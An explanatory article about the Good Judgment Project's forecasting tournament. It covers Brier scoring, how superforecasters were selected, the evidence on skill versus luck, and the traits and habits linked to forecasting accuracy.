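# How the Good Judgment Project identified superforecasters and what distinguished them

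## How did the tournament work, and how were the top 2% chosen?

The Good Judgment Project was a research project on how accurately people can forecast political and economic events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led it from 2011 to 2015 and entered it in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of events around the world. At the end of each year, the researchers ranked the volunteers by accuracy, named roughly the top 2% "superforecasters" and invited them into elite teams for the following year. The project won the tournament, and its best forecasters became well known through *Superforecasting*, a popular 2015 book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner.

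Most of the published evidence comes from three papers with Mellers as first author. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported experiments on training and teamwork, along with the first results of the elite teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, January 2015) examined which traits and habits were associated with accuracy among 743 participants, and left the superforecasters out of the main analysis. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (May 2015) covered the superforecasters themselves.

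### Tetlock's earlier study of experts

Before the tournament, Tetlock ran a study of expert judgment from 1984 to 2004. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the growth of emerging markets, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. On many of the questions the average expert did little better than guessing. Experts beat chance most easily when they looked one year ahead, and came close to guessing at three to five years. They were also overconfident. In *A Short Course in Superforecasting*, Tetlock (2015) recalls that when they were 80 or 90 percent sure, they were often right only 60 or 70 percent of the time. The experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many small ideas, did better than the "hedgehogs", who explain as much as they can with one big idea. But the study offered no prize,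 and nobody could lose publicly because Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity before they would take part. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that this design gave nobody a reason to forecast as well as they possibly could.

### The IARPA tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research that might help American intelligence agencies. In a 2011 report, the National Academy of Sciences urged those agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. IARPA responded with a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, in which five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. Each group recruited its own volunteers and ran its own website, but all five worked on the same questions and had to submit forecasts every day at 9 a.m. Eastern time. After two years the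 Good Judgment Project was so far ahead that IARPA dropped the other four groups.

IARPA chose the questions, so the researchers could not pick ones that suited their forecasters. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Another was who would win Taiwan's presidential election in January 2012, with three possible answers: Ma Ying-jeou, Tsai Ing-wen or neither. The wording had to be exact enough to settle the result. For instance, a question about a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China defined the word as at least 20 infections and five deaths.

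A tournament year lasted about nine months. The first ran from September 2011 to April 2012, and 85 questions closed in that time. The second ran from June 2012 to April 2013, and 114 questions closed. Questions stayed open for a little over 100 days on average, with a range of 2 to 418 days. Forecasters could change their answer to a question as often as they liked until it closed.

The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Participants needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Of those who met the requirements, 83% were men, 76% were US citizens and 64% had some postgraduate training, so they were not a cross-section of the public. Their average age was 36.

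Forecasters received a small payment that did not depend on their accuracy. Anyone who forecast at least 25 questions received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, plus $100 for coming back. Accurate forecasters gained status instead, because leaderboards displayed the scores of the top 10% in each experimental group.

### How the project scored a forecast

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article in a meteorology journal. Each possible answer is assigned 1 if it turned out to be right and 0 if it did not. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the forecaster gave. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

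Mellers and colleagues' 2014 paper works through the case of a forecaster who says that an event is 90% likely, and therefore 10% likely not to happen:

- If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
- If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

A forecaster who answers 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 whatever happens. Answering with complete certainty improves that score by 0.5 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 1.5 if they are wrong. Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a person believes that an event has probability p but reports q, their expected score is 2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²], which is lowest when q equals p.

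Timing counted as well. The project scored the forecast standing on each day and averaged over the days the question was open. Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, give the example of someone who says 60% for 15 days, moves to 85% for the next 15, and sees the event happen. The first half scores 0.32 a day and the second 0.045, for an average of 0.1825. Getting to the right answer in the last week was therefore worth much less than getting there in the first. (Readers who check the arithmetic elsewhere may be puzzled by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, who print 0.16 for a correct 60% forecast. By their own formula it should be 0.32.)

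A forecaster's result on a single question reveals little about their skill. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such events occurred in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Teams that had received training averaged a very poor score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

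Forecasters also chose which questions to answer, so someone who stuck to easy ones could get a good raw Brier score without being a good forecaster. For their analyses, the researchers therefore used a standardized Brier score, which Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*. For each question, they took a forecaster's score, subtracted the average score of the other people in the same condition (the experimental group to which the project had assigned them), and divided by the standard deviation of those scores. They then averaged the results over all the questions the person answered. With invented numbers, a score of 0.30 on a hard question with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20 becomes −0.5, which is half a standard deviation better than average. A score of 0.10 on an easy question where the average was also 0.10 becomes 0.

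On the leaderboard, by contrast, a forecaster who skipped a question received the average score of their condition on it. Mellers and colleagues explain in the January 2015 paper that forecasters therefore had an incentive to answer whenever they thought they knew more than the average person in their condition. This method removed the advantage of picking easy questions, but it also favoured people who answered many questions. If two forecasters each beat the average by 0.10 on every question they tried, the one who answered all 85 questions of the first year would score 0.10 better than average overall, while the one who answered 45 would score only about 0.05 better. The project chose its superforecasters by this leaderboard score, not the standardized one.

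### The first-year experiments

The project was also a set of experiments. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to 12 conditions, which combined three kinds of training with four kinds of group influence.

| | What the forecasters received or did |
|---|---|
| **Training** | |
| None | No instruction in forecasting |
| Scenario training | Lessons in imagining more possible futures, using decision trees and not overpredicting change |
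| Probability training | Lessons in looking up how often similar events had happened, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence |
| **Group influence** | |
| Independent | Worked alone |
| Crowd-belief | Worked alone, but saw the spread of other people's forecasts |
| Team | Discussed questions on a website with up to 24 others |
| Prediction market | Traded on the outcomes |

Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. People in teams also learned how to explain forecasts and criticize them constructively. The January 2015 paper describes nine conditions instead of 12. It leaves out the three market conditions because individual traders have no Brier scores.

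Probability training improved accuracy more than scenario training, which was better than no training. Team members were more accurate than crowd-belief forecasters, who were more accurate than people working alone. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, forecasts from the middle two weeks scored an average of 0.40 for untrained people working alone and 0.30 for teams with probability training. In the second year, the researchers kept what had worked best, dropped scenario training and the crowd-belief conditions, and added a condition for the elite teams.

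### The selection rule

Entry tests, credentials and interviews played no part in the choice. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe it as resting on a single measure, performance rank at the end of the season. Horowitz and colleagues, who later reconstructed the procedure, give the fullest account of the rules, and with the 2014 paper the steps are these:

1. The researchers ranked the forecasters within each of the 12 conditions, using leaderboard scores for those who gave probabilities and earnings for those who traded in markets.
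2. Only people who had forecast at least 45 questions were eligible.
3. The top five in each condition received an invitation, which made 60 places.
4. If somebody declined, the place went to the next most accurate eligible forecaster.
5. The 60 formed five teams of 12. A 2013 newspaper column by David Brooks, which Tetlock reproduces, adds that the researchers made up the teams at random.

The average participant answered 48 questions in the first year, so the 45-question minimum must have ruled out many people, some of them perhaps very accurate.

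Because forecasters were ranked within conditions, the 60 superforecasters were people who did very well compared with others in the same situation, rather than the 60 most accurate people in the project. Somebody who came sixth in a trained team condition was not selected, even if they scored better than the person who came fifth among untrained people working alone. This method made sense because market earnings and Brier scores are on different scales, and an overall ranking would have rewarded people for the luck of being assigned to training or a team.

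The 60 people chosen were about 2.7% of the forecasters, not exactly 2%. The 2014 paper reports 2,246 people at the start of the first year, 1,593 giving probabilities and 653 trading in markets, so a strict 2% would have been 45 people. The cut-off also did not mark a natural boundary. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) notes that 2% of forecasters were in the top 2% and that Tetlock then gave them a name.

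The 2% figure would fit a larger pool. Sixty is 2% of 3,000, the number of participants in Brooks's column, and Mellers told the magazine Luckbox for *The Superforecasters* that the total was between 3,000 and 4,000 in each of the first two years. These larger numbers probably include people who signed up but never started, though neither Brooks nor Mellers explains the count. Tetlock and Gardner write of "a couple of thousand" volunteers in the first year, which roughly agrees with the paper.

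The book's other number, more than 20,000 people over the whole project, consists mostly of people who signed up late. The second year began with only 1,648 participants. According to Luckbox, a radio interview near the end of the third year brought in 20,000 new volunteers, but many quit when they found out how much work it was, and about 5,000 remained by the end. Far fewer people forecast seriously for a long time. One analysis of the last three years, which Mellers and colleagues describe in the 2019 chapter, found just over 1,700 forecasters with 25 or more questions each.

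### Life in an elite team

The idea of grouping the best forecasters together came from research on schools, where able students seem to gain from working with others of similar ability. The researchers informally asked other experts what would happen. Some expected that the top forecasters had been lucky and would fall back toward the average, or that the label would make them overconfident. Others thought that past performance and intelligence would keep them accurate, and that working with other strong forecasters would help. The elite teams were the most accurate group in the second year by a wide margin.

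Members of elite and regular teams alike worked online, usually under usernames and with no appointed leader. They entered their own forecasts, discussed them on a forum and could see how accurate each teammate had been. But everyone on an elite team had a record of high accuracy and the title of superforecaster, and all elite teams received training, while only some regular teams did.

The largest visible difference between superforecasters and other forecasters was how much they worked. In the second year, superforecasters answered an average of 95 questions, compared with 61 for members of regular teams. They also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for regular team members and 1.4 for people working alone. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, they were more likely than others to share news and ask their teammates questions. Mellers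 told Luckbox that they corrected each other's mistakes and debated each other's reasoning, and that putting them together "was like putting these people on steroids."

Horowitz and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the team from the skill of its members by comparing forecasters just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should have been about equally skilled. An invitation to an elite team improved the next year's accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation (0.265, with a standard error of 0.035). They attribute the improvement to teamwork, and they may be right, but the invitation also came with training and a flattering title, and some of the people just below the cut-off had been working alone. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of teamwork and these other differences.

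The project repeated the selection at the end of each year and moved the new top performers into elite teams for the next year. Warren Hatch, who was on a regular team before he became a superforecaster, recalled in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that "some of the better team members disappeared."

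## Was their success skill or luck?

When a couple of thousand people answer the same questions, some will finish near the top by chance, so one good year is weak evidence of skill. The following year is a better test, because skilled forecasters should stay near the top while those who were lucky fall back toward the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Mellers and colleagues set out this test in the 2014 paper, but they also thought that working in elite teams might make skilled forecasters even better. That makes the result harder to interpret, because gains from teamwork could hide regression to the mean.

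### The second-year results

The superforecasters did not regress toward the mean. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for questions open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Regular teams, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Regular teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
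| Working alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives 81% to the right answer scores 0.07, and one who gives it 64% scores 0.26. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in its last week, when far more information was available.

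Superforecasters' lead over trained teams was larger in a question's first week (0.15) than in its last (0.09). Frequent updating should have helped them most just before a question closed, so it cannot fully explain their lead. A preference for easy questions cannot fully explain it either. The scores in the table are raw averages, but superforecasters also led by a wide margin on standardized scores.

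Mellers and colleagues also split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variability

Variability depends on how often the events happen, so it reflects the questions rather than the forecaster. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. A cautious person can keep it low without knowing much, by giving probabilities close to how often such events usually happen. Discrimination is harder to do well without knowledge, because it requires giving high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to those that don't. Superforecasters did better than trained team members on both, and much of their lead came from discrimination. Like every other group, they were somewhat overconfident.

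The 2014 paper found no evidence of regression to the mean in the second year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (May 2015) reported the same for two years in a row and described superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created."

### Consistency among ordinary forecasters

Everyone else in the tournament provides a cleaner test of skill, because they never joined an elite team. In the January 2015 paper, Mellers and colleagues examined 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts. Their average raw Brier score was 0.30, clearly better than the 0.53 they would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. But the group could have beaten chance even if everyone in it had the same ability.

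The researchers tested whether some people were consistently better than others by calculating Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well people's results on some questions agree with their results on the rest. Alpha is close to 0 when scores are pure luck and 1 when they are perfectly consistent. In this study, it was 0.88.

They also ranked people after the first 25 questions had closed, when the average person had answered only 15 of them, and followed the 100 best and the 100 worst through the remaining 174 questions. Over that period, the two groups differed by an average of 0.54 on the standardized Brier score. The unit is the standard deviation of scores on a single question, where luck produces large differences between people. Averages over many questions vary much less. The standard deviation of people's overall scores was only 0.29, so the groups were almost two of those standard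 deviations apart.

Accuracy also carried over between different kinds of question. People who did well on yes-or-no questions tended to do well on questions with several possible answers, and the same was true across world regions and between short and long questions.

Some of the 743 had training or teammates and others had neither, so the lasting advantages of their conditions may explain part of this consistency. Atanasov and Himmelstein avoided the problem by studying 515 people who all worked alone and comparing each with others in the same condition. They randomly divided each person's questions into two halves. Accuracy on the two halves had a correlation of 0.74, even though each half averaged only about 21 questions. The usual formula for estimating the reliability of a test twice as long, 2r/(1 + r), gives 0.85 for both halves together, close to the 0.88 in the January 2015 paper.

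The skill may not have been inborn, since people can also be consistently accurate because they read the news carefully every day. When Atanasov and Himmelstein used only each person's last forecast on a question, the correlation was 0.83, compared with 0.68 for first forecasts. They suggest that last forecasts partly reflect the effort people put into updating, which also differs reliably from person to person.

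The same pattern appeared, less strongly, in a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The correlation between forecasters' accuracy on two sets of questions was 0.36 among 326 volunteers, some of whom had made only five forecasts. It was 0.54 among 547 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs.

### From one year to the next

Comparing different years is a harder test than comparing random halves of the same questions, because people's motivation and circumstances change. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) cites a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 from Tetlock and Gardner's book. Atanasov and Himmelstein report lower correlations for leaderboard ranks, 0.37 between the second and third years and 0.44 between the third and fourth. For prediction-market traders, whose rank depended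 on their earnings, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18.

Several differences in method could explain the gap between 0.65 and the lower figures. One is that the leaderboard filled in scores for skipped questions, which makes forecasters look more alike. Another is the use of ranks, which don't show how far apart forecasters are. In the January 2015 data, the worst forecaster was about 4.6 standard deviations worse than average, while the best was about 2 better. If very poor forecasters stay very poor, they raise a correlation between scores but have little effect on a correlation between ranks.

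Leaderboards also compared people only with others in their own condition. In a correlation across the whole project, the lasting benefits of training and teamwork would count as consistency. Kokotajlo does not say whether the 0.65 is a project-wide correlation or which years it covers. The lower figures are probably the better guide because they describe the leaderboard used to select superforecasters.

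### How far should the top 2% have fallen?

Even when skill is real, forecasters at the very top should usually slip a little the next year. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 2% starts 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, and its members average 2.42 above it. Their expected average for the next year is 2.42 multiplied by the year-to-year correlation.

| Year-to-year correlation | Expected average next year | Share still in the top 2% |
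|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.97 | about one in eight |
| 0.65 | 1.57 | about a quarter |
| 0.95 | 2.30 | about 70% |

These numbers are approximate because the real scores had a longer tail of poor forecasters than a normal distribution would. Compared with them, the reported results look surprisingly good. Kokotajlo, again citing the book, writes that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, with some regression to the mean. For consistency alone to explain the 70%, the correlation would have to be about 0.95, far above the estimates from the tournament.

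Kokotajlo takes "kept their status" to mean staying in the top 2%. But superforecasters were now in a separate experimental condition, so the project could not simply reapply its original selection rule. The 70% might be the share who ranked high enough among all forecasters or the share who were invited back, and it might leave out people who quit. If Kokotajlo's reading is right, something must have made the superforecasters better in their second year.

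### What the elite teams added

Joining an elite team, with the training and title that came with it, may have improved the top scorers' second-year results. The researchers invited all of the top scorers rather than a random half, which left no comparable group outside the elite team. The results therefore cannot be used to separate the skill these people already had from the help they got.

Horowitz and colleagues' comparison of people around the cut-off is the best available substitute. The leaderboard score was a noisy measure of skill, which helps the comparison because luck largely decided who landed on which side. The researchers counted everyone who was invited, including those who declined. Counting only those who accepted would have favoured more motivated people, but including everyone probably makes the estimated effect too small. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers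 accounted for other measures of first-year accuracy and how many questions people had answered.

The improvement they found, 0.265, is on the same single-question scale as the gap between the 100 best and the 100 worst. Dividing it by 0.29 gives about 0.9 standard deviations of the differences between forecasters. With a correlation of 0.65, the expected fall was from 2.42 to 1.57, or 0.85 standard deviations, so the boost from an elite team was about large enough to cancel it. Adding the boost to the example also raises the share who stay in the top 2% from about a quarter to between 60 and 70%, close to the figure in the book.

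This match may be partly a coincidence. The 0.29 comes from a different sample, and an invitation may have affected people far above the cut-off differently. A correlation of 0.40 would also leave a much larger fall to explain. Still, the calculation shows that superforecasters could have been partly lucky in their first year without any visible decline in their second. The lack of regression to the mean is good evidence that the whole programme of selection and teamwork worked, but it does not rule out luck in the selection.

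### Could 100 questions reveal the best forecaster?

A mathematical argument gives another reason to be cautious about individual rankings. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a tournament in which 300 contestants answered 100 yes-or-no questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. On each question, a contestant's forecast was randomly too high or too low by that contestant's typical error, which ranged from 0 for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst.

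In one-on-one comparisons, a contestant whose errors were 5 points smaller than an opponent's had about a 75% chance of getting the better score, and one whose errors were 10 points smaller had around a 90% chance. But the tournament's winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won.

Aldous explains this with a simpler case in which every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and always scores exactly 25 over the 100 questions (Aldous uses half the Brier score). A contestant who randomly says 40% or 60% scores 26 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, so they have roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster with a lower score. If 100 people forecast like this, the luckiest will probably score about 23.5, which is better than the perfect forecaster's 25.

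The effect is strongest when the best forecasters are almost perfect. When Aldous raised the errors to between 15 and 45 points, the best contestants became more likely to win, though still less likely than intuition suggests. The model also assumes that contestants make independent mistakes, but Aldous acknowledges that real forecasters read much of the same news and often err in the same direction. He still thinks the project's strategy deserves scrutiny, because it treated a good result in one tournament as strong evidence of ability.

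But the project needed to find 60 good forecasters, which is much easier than finding the single best one. A better forecaster usually beats a worse one, so a group of high scorers will be more skilled on average than everyone else, even if it includes some lucky people and misses some of the best. Even in Aldous's most extreme simulation, the typical winner was well above average. The simulations give more reason to doubt the exact order at the top, or the ability of any one superforecaster after a single year, than to doubt the skill of the group. The high consistency among ordinary forecasters does not remove this doubt, because much of that consistency may come from the difference between poor forecasters and the rest.

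### How early can skill be spotted?

The comparison of the 100 best and 100 worst suggests that 25 closed questions are enough to separate strong forecasters from weak ones before the year ends. When answers will not be known for years, waiting for even 25 takes too long, so Atanasov and Himmelstein tested measures that do not require any outcomes.

The most successful measure was how close a forecaster's predictions were to the crowd's. If a forecaster gives a probability p and the crowd's combined forecast is c, the forecaster's score for that day is 2(p − c)², which is the Brier score with the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome. For example, someone who says 70% when the crowd says 80% scores 0.02. A crowd's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, so people who independently come close to it are likely to be accurate too.

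Forecasters' closeness to the crowd correlated at 0.60 with their accuracy on other questions, not far below the 0.74 for accuracy itself. The correlation was still 0.52 using only each person's first forecast on a question, and that closeness score can be calculated as soon as a few people have answered. In an earlier test that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, researchers scored pairs of forecasters on 30 questions, and the one closer to the crowd was more accurate on other questions in about 65% of pairs.

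Closeness to the crowd's forecast remained useful even when Atanasov and Himmelstein already knew how accurate people had been on half of their questions. The best candidates were also willing to give probabilities far from 50%. The forecasters in this analysis worked alone, but people who can see the crowd's forecast can get a perfect score by copying it. The measure also penalizes anyone who is right when the crowd is wrong, so it is better for assembling a reliable group than for finding an exceptional forecaster with unusual views.

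## Which traits and habits went with accuracy?

The researchers looked for the sources of forecasting skill by comparing superforecasters with everyone else, in the May 2015 paper, and by comparing 743 ordinary forecasters with each other, in the January 2015 paper. The second comparison better shows how much each trait or habit mattered, because superforecasters also worked in conditions that nobody else had.

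### How superforecasters differed from other forecasters

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* offers four explanations for the group's success: abilities and thinking styles, forecasting skills, motivation, and stimulating surroundings. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the evidence for them. Superforecasters scored higher than the average forecaster on fluid intelligence (reasoning through new problems), crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge) and actively open-minded thinking (willingness to look for evidence against one's own beliefs). They also tried more questions and updated their forecasts more often. Compared with members of regular teams, members of superforecaster teams shared more information, encouraged each other more, and examined their successes and failures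 in more depth. About two thirds of superforecasters had postgraduate degrees, but this hardly distinguished them from other participants.

The main forecasting skill in the list is scope sensitivity, which means adjusting a probability to the size of the question, such as the length of time it covers. In an example from Tetlock and Gardner's book, regular forecasters gave Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance within six. Superforecasters said 15% and 24%. If the risk is the same in each three-month period, a 15% chance over three months implies 1 − 0.85², or about 28%, over six, which is close to the superforecasters' 24%. A 40% chance implies 64%, far above the regular forecasters' 41%.

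The evidence on motivation is weaker than it looks. The selection rules favoured people who answered many questions, so superforecasters were bound to be more active than average. Their title and keen teammates then gave them new reasons to work hard. The test scores are less open to these objections because participants took the tests before each season began.

The 2017 paper also tested whether superforecasters reasoned better about things other than world events. In one problem, a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and a doctor can order a scan that cannot change which disease is most likely. Ordering it is a mistake, because the treatment would be the same whatever the result. Across a set of such tasks, superforecasters did as well as or better than regular forecasters and undergraduates. However, Mellers and colleagues chose regular forecasters who had worked alone and had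 no training in probability, so some of the difference may come from what superforecasters had learned during the tournament.

### What went with accuracy among the 743

In their January 2015 paper, Mellers and colleagues correlated each trait and habit with the standardized Brier score. Higher Brier scores mean larger errors, so a negative correlation means people with more of the trait were more accurate.

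| Measure | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | −0.49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Pattern reasoning (Raven's matrices) | −0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | −0.18 and −0.20 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Cognitive reflection (resisting an obvious wrong answer) | −0.15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
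| Numeracy | −0.09 |
| Need for closure (wanting to settle matters quickly) | 0.03 |
| Number of questions answered | 0.07 |
| Seeing oneself as a hedgehog rather than a fox | 0.09 |

A correlation of −0.23 means forecasters one standard deviation above average in pattern reasoning were typically 0.23 standard deviations more accurate. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in accuracy between people that the trait or habit accounts for, which is about 5% for pattern reasoning and 24% for the number of forecasts per question. Most of these figures do not show causation, except those for training and teamwork, which the researchers assigned at random.

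Political knowledge test scores had a correlation of about 0.2 with forecasting accuracy. One sentence in the paper gives this correlation as 0.59, but the full correlation table shows that 0.59 is the correlation between the first-year and second-year knowledge tests.

Mellers and colleagues then combined the measures to see how well each kind predicted accuracy. The multiple correlation, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.31 for traits (intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness) and 0.34 for the situation (training and teamwork). It was 0.54 for two behaviours, the number of forecasts per question and the time spent deliberating. For all seven measures together it was 0.64, meaning that they accounted for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. These figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers fitted the models and judged them on the same data.

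People's behaviour during the tournament predicted their accuracy better than what the researchers knew about them beforehand, partly because behaviour reflects both traits and working conditions. For instance, team members spent longer on questions, and people who did well on the intelligence tests updated their forecasts more often.

### Intelligence and numeracy

The forecasters were already a select group. On a short form of Raven's matrices, in which people work out the missing piece of a visual pattern, they averaged 8.56 out of 12, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. On the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test they averaged 2.10, close to the 2.18 of students at MIT. A longer version of that test includes this question: if all flowers have petals, and roses have petals, does it follow that roses are flowers? (It does not.) The correlations between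 ability and accuracy would probably be larger in a more varied group, because ability covers a narrower range when nearly everyone in a sample is able.

Pattern reasoning mattered less as the tournament went on. Its correlation with error weakened from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had predicted that the correlation would weaken if practice can make up for ability. But the researchers also moved some people into teams or training for the second year, which could have weakened it too.

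The low correlation between numeracy and accuracy (0.09) mostly reflects a weak test. The test had only three questions, which 93%, 92% and 86% of people answered correctly, so it barely distinguished between people. Its reliability was only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.88, so even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.31 (the square root of 0.11 × 0.88). Dividing 0.09 by 0.31 gives a rough estimate of 0.29 for the true correlation, though a correction this large is not precise.

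Later results from the Berlin Numeracy Test, a harder test, fit that estimate. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations between −0.15 and −0.28, similar to those for other measures of reasoning.

In their own analysis of 515 people who forecast alone, error had almost no correlation with having an advanced degree (0.01) or with people's ratings of their own expertise (0.00). People who described themselves as conscientious were slightly less accurate (a correlation of 0.13 with error).

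### Open-mindedness, foxes and hedgehogs

Open-mindedness was only weakly related to accuracy, although it features prominently in accounts of the superforecasters. The project measured it with seven statements that people rated from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.91, so most participants already considered themselves open-minded. Its correlation with error was −0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the differences between forecasters. It was no longer a significant predictor in a regression that controlled for intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork, although a small effect remained in a more elaborate model. In the later Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the correlation was −0.15 in one season and 0.00 in the next.

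The fox-hedgehog scale was also a weak predictor of accuracy. In Tetlock's earlier study, foxes were clearly better calibrated than hedgehogs, with a correlation of 0.30 to 0.35. In the tournament, the correlation between seeing oneself as a hedgehog and error was only 0.09, and Atanasov and Himmelstein found 0.08 in the four-year data using a longer questionnaire. Open-mindedness had a correlation of almost the same size, 0.10, so both are better described as weak predictors, although Mellers and colleagues treat open-mindedness as significant and the fox-hedgehog scale as a null result. The project never used the scale to choose superforecasters, although David Epstein's popular book *Range* (2019) describes them as the "foxiest" forecasters.

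A flexible way of thinking may still be useful despite these results, because people may be poor judges of their own thinking, and those who have read about foxes and hedgehogs know which answer looks better. The explanations people wrote for their forecasts are more informative. In research by Karvetski and colleagues that Atanasov and Himmelstein summarize, forecasters who often compared an event with similar past cases made smaller errors (−0.18 in one sample and −0.32 in another), as did those who weighed opposing considerations (−0.20 and −0.28).

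### Frequent, small updates

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) measured the size of forecast updates as well as their frequency, using 481 questions from all four years and the 515 people who forecast alone. For example, someone who enters 25%, enters 25% again, moves to 45% and then drops to 9% has made three different forecasts and one confirmation, with an average change of 28 percentage points. The typical person made two forecasts per question, 20 points apart.

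The researchers measured habits on half of each person's questions and errors on the other half. People who made large changes to their forecasts had larger errors (0.45), and people who updated often had smaller ones (−0.32). People who made small, frequent updates had an average Brier score of 0.29, while those who made large, infrequent ones averaged 0.43.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Anna and Ben forecast an event that does not happen, on a question open for 100 days. Anna starts at 30% and lowers her forecast every 20 days. Ben starts at 60% and changes his forecast once. The last row shows how Ben would have done if he had started at 30%.

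| | Days 1–20 | Days 21–40 | Days 41–60 | Days 61–80 | Days 81–100 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 25% | 20% | 12% | 5% | 0.08 |
| Ben | 60% | 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% | 0.43 |
| Ben, starting at 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 0.11 |

Ben's single update was good, and he reached 5% before Anna did. He scored badly because his first forecast was poor, which is also why he had to change it so much.

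The real data show much the same thing. The size of people's updates was most closely related to the accuracy of their first forecasts, made before any updating, and much less to the accuracy of their last. How often people updated was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts but strongly related to the accuracy of their last. Small updates are therefore mainly a sign that someone started with an accurate forecast, while frequent updates help people keep up with events.

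Telling people to make smaller updates would be bad advice. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each update had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller updates made the scores as much as 4% worse, while updates 20–30% larger improved them by about 0.3%. About 65% of the participants would have done better with larger updates. The best forecasters made small updates because they needed only small ones, and if anything they reacted slightly too little to news.

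### How far did updating cause accuracy?

Updating often must help to some extent, because the tournament scored forecasts every day and the answer usually becomes clearer as the closing date approaches. Someone who follows the news and updates will beat an equally skilled person who made one forecast two months earlier. This fits the January 2015 paper, in which Mellers and colleagues found that the relationship between updating and accuracy disappeared when they used only first forecasts and grew stronger when they used only last ones.

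People who updated their forecasts often also logged in more, clicked on more news links and scored higher on political knowledge and open-mindedness. The project did not randomly assign how often people updated, so the −0.49 correlation combines the benefit of updating with the effects of effort, interest and knowledge. It does not show how much an ordinary forecaster would gain by updating more often.

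Effort alone did not guarantee accuracy. Re-entering an old forecast takes work, yet people who did it more were slightly less accurate than others with similar updating habits. People who made small changes scored higher on fluid intelligence than those who made large ones, but did not seem to work harder.

The benefit of extra updates probably also shrinks. Atanasov and colleagues separately examined 175 superforecasters, who averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and 11 points per change, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points in the main sample. Superforecasters who updated more often than others in this group were not significantly more accurate, but those who made smaller changes still were.

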